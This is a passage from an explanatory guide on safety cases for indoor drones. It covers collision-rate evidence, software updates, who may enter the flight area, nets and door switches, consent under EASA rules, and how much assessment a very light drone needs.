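A collision count can also show that the claimed rate is wrong. If the drone averages one collision per 100 hours, it has about a 10% chance of at least one collision in its first ten hours of service, so one early collision is a reason to investigate but not proof that the claim is false. The chance of two or more in those ten hours is only about 0.5%, so after a second collision the company should withdraw the approval and estimate the rate again.

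Automatic software updates are a particular problem because they could replace the tested policy overnight. EU product rules for outdoor drones allow an update to a drone already on the market only if the drone still complies afterwards. An indoor operator can go further by switching off automatic updates and recording the software version before each flight.

### Who may be in the room

Keeping people out of the room can reduce the risk to them far more quickly than improving the policy. Suppose a drone has CAD2RL's collision rate, and 1% of collisions hit a person when one is present. With someone always in the room, the drone would hit a person every 2.7 flight hours on average. If someone were there by mistake for only one flight hour in 500, the average would rise to about 1,350 hours. The drone would still crash just as often, so this would be useful only for testing.

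| Access | What it requires | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the flight area | A locked or guarded room and a search before take-off | Someone was hidden or has a key |
| People stay behind nets or use the room at other times | A net with room to stretch, or a fixed timetable | A gap in the net, or a cleaner who arrives early |
| Trained staff may enter | Instructions, eye protection, few people and a tested stop | Staff get used to the drone and stop watching it |
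| The public may enter | Strong evidence about children, crowds and unexpected behaviour | Someone does something that no test included |

If the job can wait until the room is empty, it is usually best to fly then. A door switch that makes the drone land when someone opens the door is better than relying on a sign. The drone has to land before the person can reach it. If the flight path is 3 metres from the door and the person walks at 1 metre per second, the drone has three seconds to land.

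Nets are suitable when people and drones must use a room at the same time. They work even when the policy, monitor and backup all fail. The operator still has to check for gaps and for loose parts small enough to pass through the mesh.

Training staff makes a difference only if they can pay attention to the drone. EASA's definition of an "involved person" for outdoor flights is a useful test indoors. The person must explicitly agree to take part, receive safety instructions and be free to watch the drone and move out of its way. Someone busy with other work, such as a trained employee unpacking boxes in the storeroom, does not qualify. The company should either have staff stop work while the drone passes or design the flight as if they had no training.

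Admitting the public requires the most evidence because the operator can't choose who comes in. A visitor may be a toddler, may not see or hear the drone, or may try to catch it. Good results with trained adults don't show that the drone is safe around these visitors. The operator would need to repeat the dummy trials in crowded layouts, then fly for a long period with members of the public behind nets.

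### What consent can and cannot do

Explicit consent gives people a chance to refuse and ensures they know how to respond if something goes wrong. It doesn't make the drone less likely to hit them, and an employer's safety duties remain even if every employee agrees.

EASA does not accept a notice on a ticket as consent to a drone flying at an event, because the operator has to obtain each person's agreement and make sure they understand the risk. A sign at a building's entrance can warn visitors, but it does not meet those requirements either, and someone with a hospital appointment has little choice about walking past it.

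Employees may also feel unable to refuse a manager's request, so the employer should offer them a way to do the same work away from the drone without penalty. Consent to being near the drone should be separate from consent to being filmed, since a person might accept one and not the other. A young child cannot give informed consent to either. If the operator cannot get meaningful consent from everyone in the room, the flight should either be safe enough to go ahead without it or take place when those who have not given it are elsewhere.

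### Whether a very light drone needs a safety case

A team could reasonably object to doing all this for a very light drone. The 56-gram Delft drone would gain only 1.1 J of kinetic energy in a 2-metre fall, 7% of the lower US threshold. Requiring 300 hours of test flights could cost far more than any injury the drone is likely to cause, and could push a team towards a heavier drone that has more paperwork but is more dangerous.

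A very light drone needs less evidence of safety than a heavier one, but it still needs an assessment. It has rotors and a battery, and it can cause an accident without touching anyone. EASA gives the example of a drone distracting a driver by flying near the car. Indoors, a 56-gram drone could startle someone who is on a ladder or carrying boiling water.

A weight below 250 grams doesn't prove that a drone is safe. The EU's operating rules cite studies of security risks, not injuries, to justify their 250-gram registration threshold. The CAA warns that even small drones can injure people.

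A one-page safety case may be enough for a guarded drone of about 50 grams flown slowly in a laboratory among a few adults wearing eye protection. It should record the drone's weight, the gaps in its guards, the room, who may be present, who can stop the flight and what would end the approval. The team could accept occasional bumps and would not need to prove a collision rate of one per 100 hours. To fly the same drone in a nursery, the team could reuse the weight and impact calculations but would need new evidence about eyes, hair and children who try to grab the drone.
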